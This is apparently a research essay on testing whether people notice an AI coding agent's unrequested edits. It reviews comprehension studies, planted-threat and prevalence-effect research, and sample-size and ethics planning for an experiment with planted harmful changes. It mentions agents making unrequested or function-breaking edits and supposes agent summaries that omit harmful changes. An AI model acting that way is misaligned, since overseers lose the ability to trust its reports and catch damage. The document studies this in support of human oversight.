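| Form | Question | What a right answer suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | What did the agent change? | The teammate registered the edit and thought of it without help. | People leave out changes that they know about but consider minor. |
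| Cued recall | How long did the program keep customer records before the agent's work, and how long does it keep them now? | The teammate knows both values. | The question gives away that the period changed. |
| Recognition | Which of these did the agent change: the retention period, the login timeout, the backup schedule or the currency format? | The teammate can tell the real edit from plausible false ones. | Some people guess correctly. |
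| Explanation | What does the retention period control, and what happens to a record that reaches it? | The teammate understands how the code works. | People can answer without knowing that anything changed. |

The answers are often more informative together than separately. For example, a teammate who omits the retention period in free recall but recognizes it in the list has some memory of the edit but needed a prompt to retrieve it.

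Free-recall questions have to come first because the other questions give away part of the answer. A similar problem came up in a pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), when people scrolled between quiz questions to work out the answers. Shen and Tamkin then split the quiz into pages so that no question gave hints about the others on the same page.

Recognition scores also need an adjustment for guessing. If people either know an answer or choose at random, the share who know it is:

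share who know = (score − chance score) ÷ (1 − chance score)

With four options and one right answer, random guessing gives an average score of 25%, so a score of 40% means only about 20% of people knew the answer. This estimate is misleading if the false options are obviously wrong, or if they sound more likely than the truth. Experimenters can check for this by giving the questions to people who have never seen the code.

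### What students remembered of a game that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students recognition and explanation questions. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe with a 5-by-5 board and two symbols per turn. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly, showed its edits as a diff they could accept or reject, and summarized its work in at most two sentences.

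The other students had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general help with syntax, including examples a few lines long. They had to write the program themselves or adapt the examples. Balepur and colleagues chose this comparison partly because people in studies that forbid AI often use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it, and about 25% did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings.

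Students with the agent finished sooner, and their games met more of the 15 scoring criteria. All the students then answered up to 12 unannounced questions that a language model had tailored to their own code. For half the questions, they had to recognize parts of their code from memory. For the other half, they saw a piece of the code and chose the best of four statements about its purpose or the effect of changing it.

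| Question | Agent | Chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% | < 0.001 |
| What is the purpose of this piece of code? | 63.0% | 86.0% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this piece of code were different? | 74.1% | 75.0% | 0.916 |

The four rows average about 67% for the agent group and 84% for the chatbot group. The largest gap is in the second row, where guessing would give 50%. After adjusting for guessing, about 19% of the agent group's answers in that row and 92% of the chatbot group's reflect knowledge. The agent group's score there has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from guessing.

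Those students may still have known what their program did, because the false alternative always worked in the same way as the real code. For example, it might center the page by a different method. A student who understood the page perfectly but had not memorized the method would have to guess, while one who had typed the code would probably recognize it. The question therefore tests memory for the exact form of the code, which people seldom need.

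The last row is closer to what a teammate needs, which is to predict the consequences of a change, and there the two groups did equally well. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. Scores were about 75%, which left some room for a difference to appear, but by a rough calculation, the data don't rule out the agent group being worse by about 18 percentage points.

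The agent group did worse on the purpose questions even with the code on the screen, so those results are harder to dismiss. But one of the three questions asked how a style rule selects the parts of a page it applies to. Anyone who knows CSS, the language for styling web pages, can answer that without having seen the project. Students with the chatbot had just been practicing such details, since 43% of their prompts asked about syntax. Part of their advantage may come from fresh knowledge of the languages rather than a better understanding of their own program.

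The agent group also had more to remember, since their files of game logic averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group. The experimenters asked students only about features they had attempted. Balepur and colleagues found that how complete a student's game was had little relation to their comprehension score, and that the agent group still scored lower after allowing for completeness. This makes it less likely that unfinished games led to easier questions.

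Students then had 20 minutes to add three features with only the restricted chatbot to help them. One was a new way to win by occupying all four corners. In a statistical model, the agent group did about 4 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better. The better code they started with accounted for a gain of about 18 points in the model, and their weaker comprehension for a loss of about 20, with a small remainder. But the experimenters randomly assigned only the tools, so students who understood their code better may also have been better at adding features for other reasons, although the model adjusted for their scores on an earlier programming quiz.

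Everyone in the agent group had both a diff and a summary, and the group still scored lower than people who wrote the code. The experiment can't show how much either one helped. Within the agent group, the seven students who at some point accepted edits file by file averaged 78%, while the six who sometimes sent their next prompt without reviewing the last edit averaged 62%. The careful reviewers had also done better on the programming quiz. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but they call the analysis exploratory.

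Students' ratings of their own understanding were more accurate than the confidence ratings in *Looks Fine to Me*, perhaps because people find it easier to judge whether they understand code than whether it contains an error they haven't found. Still, the students' ratings explained only about a third of the variation in comprehension scores across both groups.

None of the questions were about what the agent had changed, though students' comments suggest that this would have been worth asking. One said that agents would "change somewhere unexpected or even destroy the original functions." Another student's agent added board styling that the task did not require. The experimenters could have listed such additions alongside changes the agent had not made and asked students to pick out the real ones.

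### Questions about concepts, existing code and new code

In Shen and Tamkin's main experiment, developers who used AI did worse on a quiz that tested whether they had learned to use a *library*, a package of ready-made code that programmers build on. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes the quiz as being about "code they had written minutes earlier," which makes it easy to mistake for a test of memory for code.

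Shen did the work in a fellowship program run by the AI company Anthropic, and Tamkin is an Anthropic researcher. They recruited 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. All of them then answered 14 questions that asked them to explain Trio's concepts, read code or find errors.

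According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The difference was significant (p = 0.010). The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not the 17 it reports. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin expected this, because both groups had read code during the tasks, but those without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

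An engineer could do well on this quiz without remembering any of their solution, and remembering all of it wouldn't guarantee a good score. The result is therefore evidence about whether people who rely on AI learn enough to judge its work later, but it is only weak evidence about whether they noticed its edits.

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked participants mainly about code that existed before the experiment. Fifteen graduate students each added two features to a 3,818-line sports application, the first without AI and the second with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. Their scores on questions about the application did not differ significantly (48% with Copilot and 52% without it, p = 0.59).

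The questions included which function to examine if a form failed to reset and how the application would behave without a particular block of code. Neither the students nor Copilot had written most of this code, so typing the new feature by hand would not have taught them all of it. The result is also imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published averages and p-value, it is compatible with a loss of 15 percentage points, about the same as in the Trio trial.

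A programmer may know where to make a change without understanding the code around it. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), one student said that Copilot made it easier to find the place to edit. Another said that it did not necessarily help them understand because "it just kind of gave me the answer."

*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, 2026) came closest to asking about changes. Its 69 participants were students, researchers and professional developers. Each did one task with any AI tools they liked and one without AI, with up to 75 minutes per task. One task was to extend or revise an existing program, and the questions about it covered only the diff. For example, participants had to say where the newly added code calculated the total duration of each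 game. They could look at the code while they answered, so the questions tested comprehension, not recall.

With AI, participants had a median of 84 out of 100 points for completing the task and answered a median of 87.5% of the questions correctly. Without AI, the medians were 35 points and 100%. Participants had about eight valid questions per task, so 87.5% means about one wrong answer. At least half of the scores without AI were perfect, so harder questions might have revealed a larger gap. But people without AI had completed much less of the task, so they probably had less new code to search. The researchers excluded eight people who had written too little code for a language model to generate questions about it.

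| Study | Who wrote the code when AI was available | Subject of the questions | With AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Mostly the agent | The person's own program | 67% | 84% with a restricted chatbot |
| Shen and Tamkin | The participant, the assistant or both | Concepts of a new library | 50% | 67% without AI |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | The participant, AI tools or both | New code, which stayed visible | 87.5% (median) | 100% without AI (median) |
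| Qiao and colleagues | Mostly earlier developers | An existing application | 48% | 52% without AI |

Each study used its own questions, so the percentages are not comparable across studies, and the gaps between conditions are only roughly comparable. Still, in the two studies with the clearest losses, the questions covered things that people without full AI help had to work out for themselves, either the code they typed or the library they had to learn. In the study with no clear loss, the questions covered code that nobody in the experiment had written.

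### How people used the tool and what they expected

Access to AI does not determine how much people learn from the work. In the game experiment, 79% of prompts to the agent copied one or more of the task's requirements, so many students could get a working game without thinking much about its code. The engineers in the Trio trial used the same assistant in very different ways, and Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort these into six patterns.

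| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then left all the coding to the assistant | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
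| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last group is the most interesting for people who delegate to agents, because its members did not write the code and still did better than the average engineer without AI. But the group had only two engineers, and participants chose how to work, so those curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have learned more with any tool. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some people to ask about the agent's code before the quiz.

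Qiao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among the students using Copilot, the eight with the best comprehension scores switched from writing code to inspecting it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time viewing Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the higher-scoring students, so time spent reading an assistant's output is a poor sign that someone understands the code. It is again unclear whether inspecting the code improved comprehension, because students who already understood the application may have been more inclined to inspect it.

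The studies also differed in whether participants expected questions. Balepur and colleagues did not mention the questions in advance, which is closer to ordinary work, but Anthropic's summary says that engineers in the Trio trial knew a quiz would follow. In the Copilot study, all the students first worked without Copilot and took a comprehension test. By the time they used Copilot, they knew what sort of questions to expect and had spent up to half an hour with the application. These advantages could have raised their scores enough to hide a loss caused by Copilot.

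In all four studies, participants answered the questions in the same session as the coding, so timing cannot explain much of the difference between the studies. None of them measured what people remembered the next day. Memory might fade faster for code an agent wrote than for code people typed themselves. If so, the immediate scores would understate the gap. To test this, experimenters would have to question different people after each delay.

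### When looking it up is not enough

One natural objection to all these tests is that people don't need to remember what they can look up. The teammate can find the current retention period in the settings file and the old one in the version history. One student in the game experiment asked why anyone should learn such things "when the AI can build it out for you." In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions many readers' conclusion that the Trio trial proves AI makes people "slower and dumber."

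Shen and Tamkin accept part of this objection. They left questions about writing code out of the quiz because people can easily correct syntax errors with a web search or an AI query. The results of Martin-Lopez and colleagues also support the objection, because the typical participant who had used AI could still answer seven of the eight questions with the code open. A poor score on a recall probe for exact wording, names or numbers is therefore little cause for concern.

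But people look something up only when they have a reason to. The participants who searched their code did so because they were asked a question, whereas a teammate who is sure that records last 90 days has no reason to check. This teammate needs to remember that the agent changed something about customer records, and can then look up the number. A recall probe should therefore score knowing that a change occurred separately from knowing its details.

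Someone who opens the settings file for another reason may still miss the change, because only a person who remembers the old value or suspects a change has a reason to search the version history. In this case, remembering a change matters more than understanding the code.

Finding the right line doesn't help people who can't interpret it. The students who had used the agent were worse at stating the purpose of code on their screens, and the scores of the engineers who had used the assistant suffered most on questions about finding errors. People who ask the agent to explain the line depend on its account of its own work. Someone who remembers how the program used to behave can check that account against their memory.

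Sometimes people also have no chance to look. Balepur and colleagues mention outages and confidential work, when people may have to work without AI. A teammate might promise a customer in a meeting that a 60-day-old record will be available next week. By the time anyone checks the settings file, the program may have deleted the record.

An experimenter could test how much remembering changes matters by measuring what people do later. The experimenter would first ask teammates what the agent had changed, then give them a job that goes wrong if they don't know about the new retention period, such as scheduling a monthly report that uses records up to 60 days old. If those who failed to recall the edit discovered the problem as often as those who recalled it, looking it up would be good enough for that job. A separate group would have to do the job without answering any questions, because even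 "What did the agent change?" could prompt someone to check.

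## Designing a test with planted changes

Airports have planted fake threats in security screeners' ordinary work for about two decades. Many of their X-ray machines use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's belongings. Screeners seldom see a real weapon, so the fake ones keep them in practice, give them regular feedback and let the airport measure how many they catch. Under EU rules, screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

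A planted target is a good test only if it resembles a real one. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 X-ray images with planted weapons, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or was where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners found fault with 65% of the images that showed a weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed one in a bag.

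On average, screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider the rate useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more projected threats also do better on a certification test. An experiment with planted edits could likewise show correctly whether people catch more changes with a diff or a summary, while overstating the catch rate for both.

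Planted edits can look artificial. A retention period of three days would stand out, as would a variable name in a style the project never uses. Experimenters could mix planted edits with an agent's genuine ones, ask programmers outside the study to rate how realistic each edit looks, and drop any planted edits the raters can pick out.

### Inserting bugs into AI-written code

Software can also create the changes and check that they work as intended. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues did this in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), with 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described what a program should do, GPT-4o-mini wrote the code, and the researchers' software ran it against hidden tests.

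If the code failed the tests, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the software asked the same model for up to five faulty variants and gave the student the first one that compiled but failed the tests. If none did, the student got the correct code. Most of the inserted bugs were small. One made a counter go up by two instead of one, and another reversed a comparison so that a program sorted numbers in the wrong order.

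This was a study of how students repair code, and it could not show whether they would have noticed the bugs on their own. The instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. When they ran code with an inserted bug, the tests failed and the screen showed a failing case, so they knew something was wrong before they found the faulty line. Among students whose first program contained an inserted bug and who responded by editing it, 92% got it working without sending another prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, where the ready-made checks passed, programmers resolved only 39% of the silent defects. The two studies differed in many other ways, but people clearly don't have to notice a problem themselves when a test fails.

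To test noticing, experimenters should instead plant harmful changes that compile and pass every test participants can run, but fail an extra test that only the experimenters have. For example, the shorter retention period passes the project's own tests but fails a test that checks whether a 45-day-old customer record still exists the next morning. Harmless planted changes should pass the extra tests as well.

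### Why rare changes are easier to miss

Planting many changes gives an experimenter more data from each person, but frequent changes may be easier to catch. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. When tools were rare, people were also much quicker to decide, correctly, that a picture contained none.

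A later experiment by Wolfe's group with realistic X-ray images of baggage found a miss rate of 46% when threats were rare. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that training did not prevent the effect in airport staff. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found the effect in specialists who read mammograms. They missed 30% of the cancers in clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a session where it was common, according to the news report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The researchers had chosen these cases for the study, so the rates don't measure how well the specialists perform overall (Scientific American, *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*).

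The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players caught 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice recognizing the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

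There is strong overall evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more likely to answer "absent" (a Hedges' g of 1.80 for the shift in criterion), but their sensitivity hardly changed (0.13, with an interval that includes zero). *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is an exception. It reports no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

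A shift in criterion can greatly alter a catch rate even when the planted changes, the display and the reader's sensitivity stay the same. Reader A, from the earlier example, caught 60% of the planted changes when half the passages contained one. If changes were rare, A might become less willing to report them. A shift of the same size as one that raises a miss rate from 7% to 30% would cut A's catch rate to about 24% and A's false-alarm rate from 20% to about 4%.

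This calculation may exaggerate the effect on shared work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they were right, which seldom happens at work. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many misses are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance, and a code reviewer can usually go back. But *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes misses to lapses of attention, which seem at least as likely during a long review.

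All these experiments used visual search, so they don't show how much the catch rate for an agent's edits would fall when harmful edits are rare. It would probably fall, which is a concern because experiments with AI systems have used many errors. About half of the suggestions in the InkSync experiment were inaccurate, and a third of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained a silent defect. Harmful edits are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, so the catch rates from these studies may be too high.

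Experimenters can reduce the problem by planting few changes, spreading them among many routine edits and giving no feedback until the end. They can also analyze each person's first planted change separately, before success or failure has made anyone suspicious. To measure the prevalence effect, they could plant a change in every session for one group and in every tenth session for another.

A team might also want to plant changes indefinitely to keep reviewers alert, as airports do, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), occasional searches with known targets and feedback reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the same kind of target appeared in those searches. Reviewers who practice on altered settings might therefore get no better at spotting a deleted security check. *Individual differences predict low prevalence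 visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each image. Even at airports, projected threats may not look real enough to make screeners expect threats more often, according to CREST's *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets*.

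### An illustrative experiment

The following illustrative design uses assumed numbers. It tests whether people notice an agent's unrequested changes to a program that manages customer records. The experimenters record one run in which an agent fixes the program's date function and makes about 30 routine edits, then plant changes in the result. They use a recording so that everyone sees the same routine edits, since a live agent might produce different ones for each person.

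The experimenters prepare eight harmful changes and eight harmless ones. Each participant gets four of each, and the other eight passages stay as they were.

| Type of passage | Example | Number per person |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful planted change | The program deletes customer records after 30 days instead of 90. | 4 |
| Harmless planted change | An error message says "not found" instead of "missing." | 4 |
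| Untouched passage | The login timeout is still 15 minutes. | 8 |

Each passage is altered for some participants and untouched for others, because changes can differ greatly in difficulty, as the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* did. Some of the changes are harmless, which helps separate noticing a change from judging whether it is a problem. Reports of changes in untouched passages give the false-alarm rate.

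Each participant sees one of four records of the agent's work:

| Record | Where the harmful changes appear |
|---|---|
| Diff | Among all the other edits |
| Accurate summary | In a sentence each |
| Incomplete summary | Nowhere |
| Incomplete summary with the diff | Only in the diff |

Everyone can also open the project's files. People who have only the incomplete summary can find a harmful change there, but they have no particular reason to look. Their results show how many changes people find without help from the record. Comparing those results with the accurate-summary group's shows how much the missing sentences matter.

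A team that already supplies both a diff and a summary will learn the most from comparing the diff alone with the diff plus an incomplete summary. If people catch 60% of the harmful changes with the diff alone and 40% with an incomplete summary added, the summary probably drew their attention away from changes that were on the screen. If the budget allows, the experimenters could add a fifth group that sees the diff with an accurate summary.

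Half the people in each group are delegators and half are teammates. All first spend half an hour working with the original project. Then only the delegators read a brief about the faulty date function and ask the agent to fix it. The next day, everyone receives a record of the agent's work and schedules a monthly report that uses customer records up to 60 days old.

The instructions describe the job and do not ask participants to search for errors. While they work, the software records whether they open the diff or the settings file, and whether they question or reverse a planted change. The job gives them a practical reason to care about the retention period, but some other harmful changes should be unrelated to the report. Otherwise, the experiment would test only changes that interfere with people's work.

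After the job, the experimenters close the files and ask questions in a fixed order, with the open ones first:

1. Is there anything about the project that you would raise with a colleague?
2. What did the agent change?
3. For each change you named, what does it do, and should it stay?
4. Which of these 16 passages did the agent change?

The main catch rate is the share of harmful changes that a participant describes correctly in answer to the first two questions. A correct description names both the passage and how it changed, so an answer that says only "the settings look different" gets no credit. Two people score the answers without knowing which record each participant saw.

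Researchers can calculate d′ and the false-alarm rate from the list of passages. The later answers and the software's log show whether people also understood the change, judged it harmful and acted on it.

### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose the experimenters want to tell a catch rate of 40% from one of 60%. They use the conventional two-sided significance level of 5%, which limits how often they would find a difference by chance if there were none. They also want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large if it exists. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of independent observations per group is:

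n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.40 and 0.60, the expression in brackets is about 1.97. Its square is 3.88, and dividing by 0.04 gives about 97 observations per group.

Four harmful changes per person do not provide four independent observations, because someone who catches one is more likely to catch another. The *design effect* corrects for this. If each person gets *m* changes and the correlation between results from the same person is *ρ*, then:

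design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

A correlation of 0 means that catching one change is unrelated to catching another, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone catches all of them or none. With four changes and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Each group then needs 97 × 1.6 ≈ 155 observations, or about 39 people with four changes each.

| Harmful changes per person | Design effect | People per group |
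|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 97 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 39 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 30 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 24 |

Planting four changes instead of one reduces the number of people needed in each group by 58. Planting 20 instead of four reduces it by only another 15 and makes harmful changes far more common than they are likely to be at work. Four is therefore a reasonable compromise. But the correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and the experimenters should estimate it in a pilot study. If it were 0.5, each group would need 61 people with four changes.

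To compare the records separately for delegators and teammates, the experimenters need 39 people for each of the eight combinations of role and record, or 312 in all. If they only compared the records with both roles combined, 156 would be enough. To test whether a record helps delegators more than teammates, they would need roughly twice as many people in each combination to detect a 20-point difference in how much it helps.

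Smaller differences take more people to detect. Telling 45% from 55% would require about 157 people in each group, with four changes per person. Testing all six pairs of the four records would increase the chance of a false positive, so the experimenters should choose their main comparison in advance. They should also recruit extra people to replace those who don't return on the second day.

Even a study with 312 people would test only eight harmful changes in one project. The design effect accounts for similarities between results from the same person, but adding more people would not show whether the findings apply to other kinds of change. To learn that, the experimenters would have to prepare more changes, preferably in several projects, and give each person a different set of four.

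### Consent, debriefing and removal

A realistic test requires some secrecy. If the consent form says that the agent's work contains four harmful changes, participants will search for them. The form can instead say that the study is about working with an AI agent, that the agent's work may contain errors, and that the researchers will explain some details only at the end. People who object to withheld information can then decline to take part. Mentioning errors may raise catch rates somewhat, but if everyone reads the same form, it should affect comparisons between the records less than the rates themselves. An ethics committee should decide beforehand whether the secrecy is justified.

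Pădurean and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics committee. Their students knew that the model was likely to make mistakes, but the screen did not show which bugs the researchers had inserted. A questionnaire right after the tasks described the model as one that deliberately made mistakes. One student replied that they had suspected this, and suggested that language models learn bad habits from each other and that wrong answers keep users engaged. A clear debriefing can prevent such misunderstandings by explaining who inserted the errors and why.

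Participants in the illustrative experiment should see a list of every planted change, with the agent's own mistakes marked separately. The experimenters should explain that the changes were meant to be hard to notice, answer questions, and let people withdraw their data. They can ask participants not to discuss the changes until the study is over, since warning a colleague could spoil that person's results.

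Consent is harder to ensure at work, where employees may feel unable to refuse. Airport screeners can face retraining because of their catch rates, and a software company could use planted changes to judge its programmers in the same way. If the test is meant to compare diffs with summaries, researchers should withhold individual results from managers and report only group averages.

Planting changes in a shared project can also affect people who never agreed to take part. A fictional gun used to test a screener exists only in the X-ray image, but a planted edit in a live project can change what the program does for everyone who uses it. A colleague outside the study could copy the altered setting into another file, or an agent could read it and base further edits on it. It is safest to run the experiment on a separate copy of the project, with invented customer records and no connection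 to the real system.

If a team insists on testing during live work, it should plant changes only in a version that cannot reach customers. Someone who is not a participant should hold the full list and have the authority to stop the test. The software should block any merge that still contains a planted change. At the end, the team should reverse each change, compare the files with a saved original and search for copies elsewhere. A live test should not include changes that could do permanent damage. For example, if a planted change shortened a 90-day retention period, restoring the setting would not bring back records that had already been deleted.
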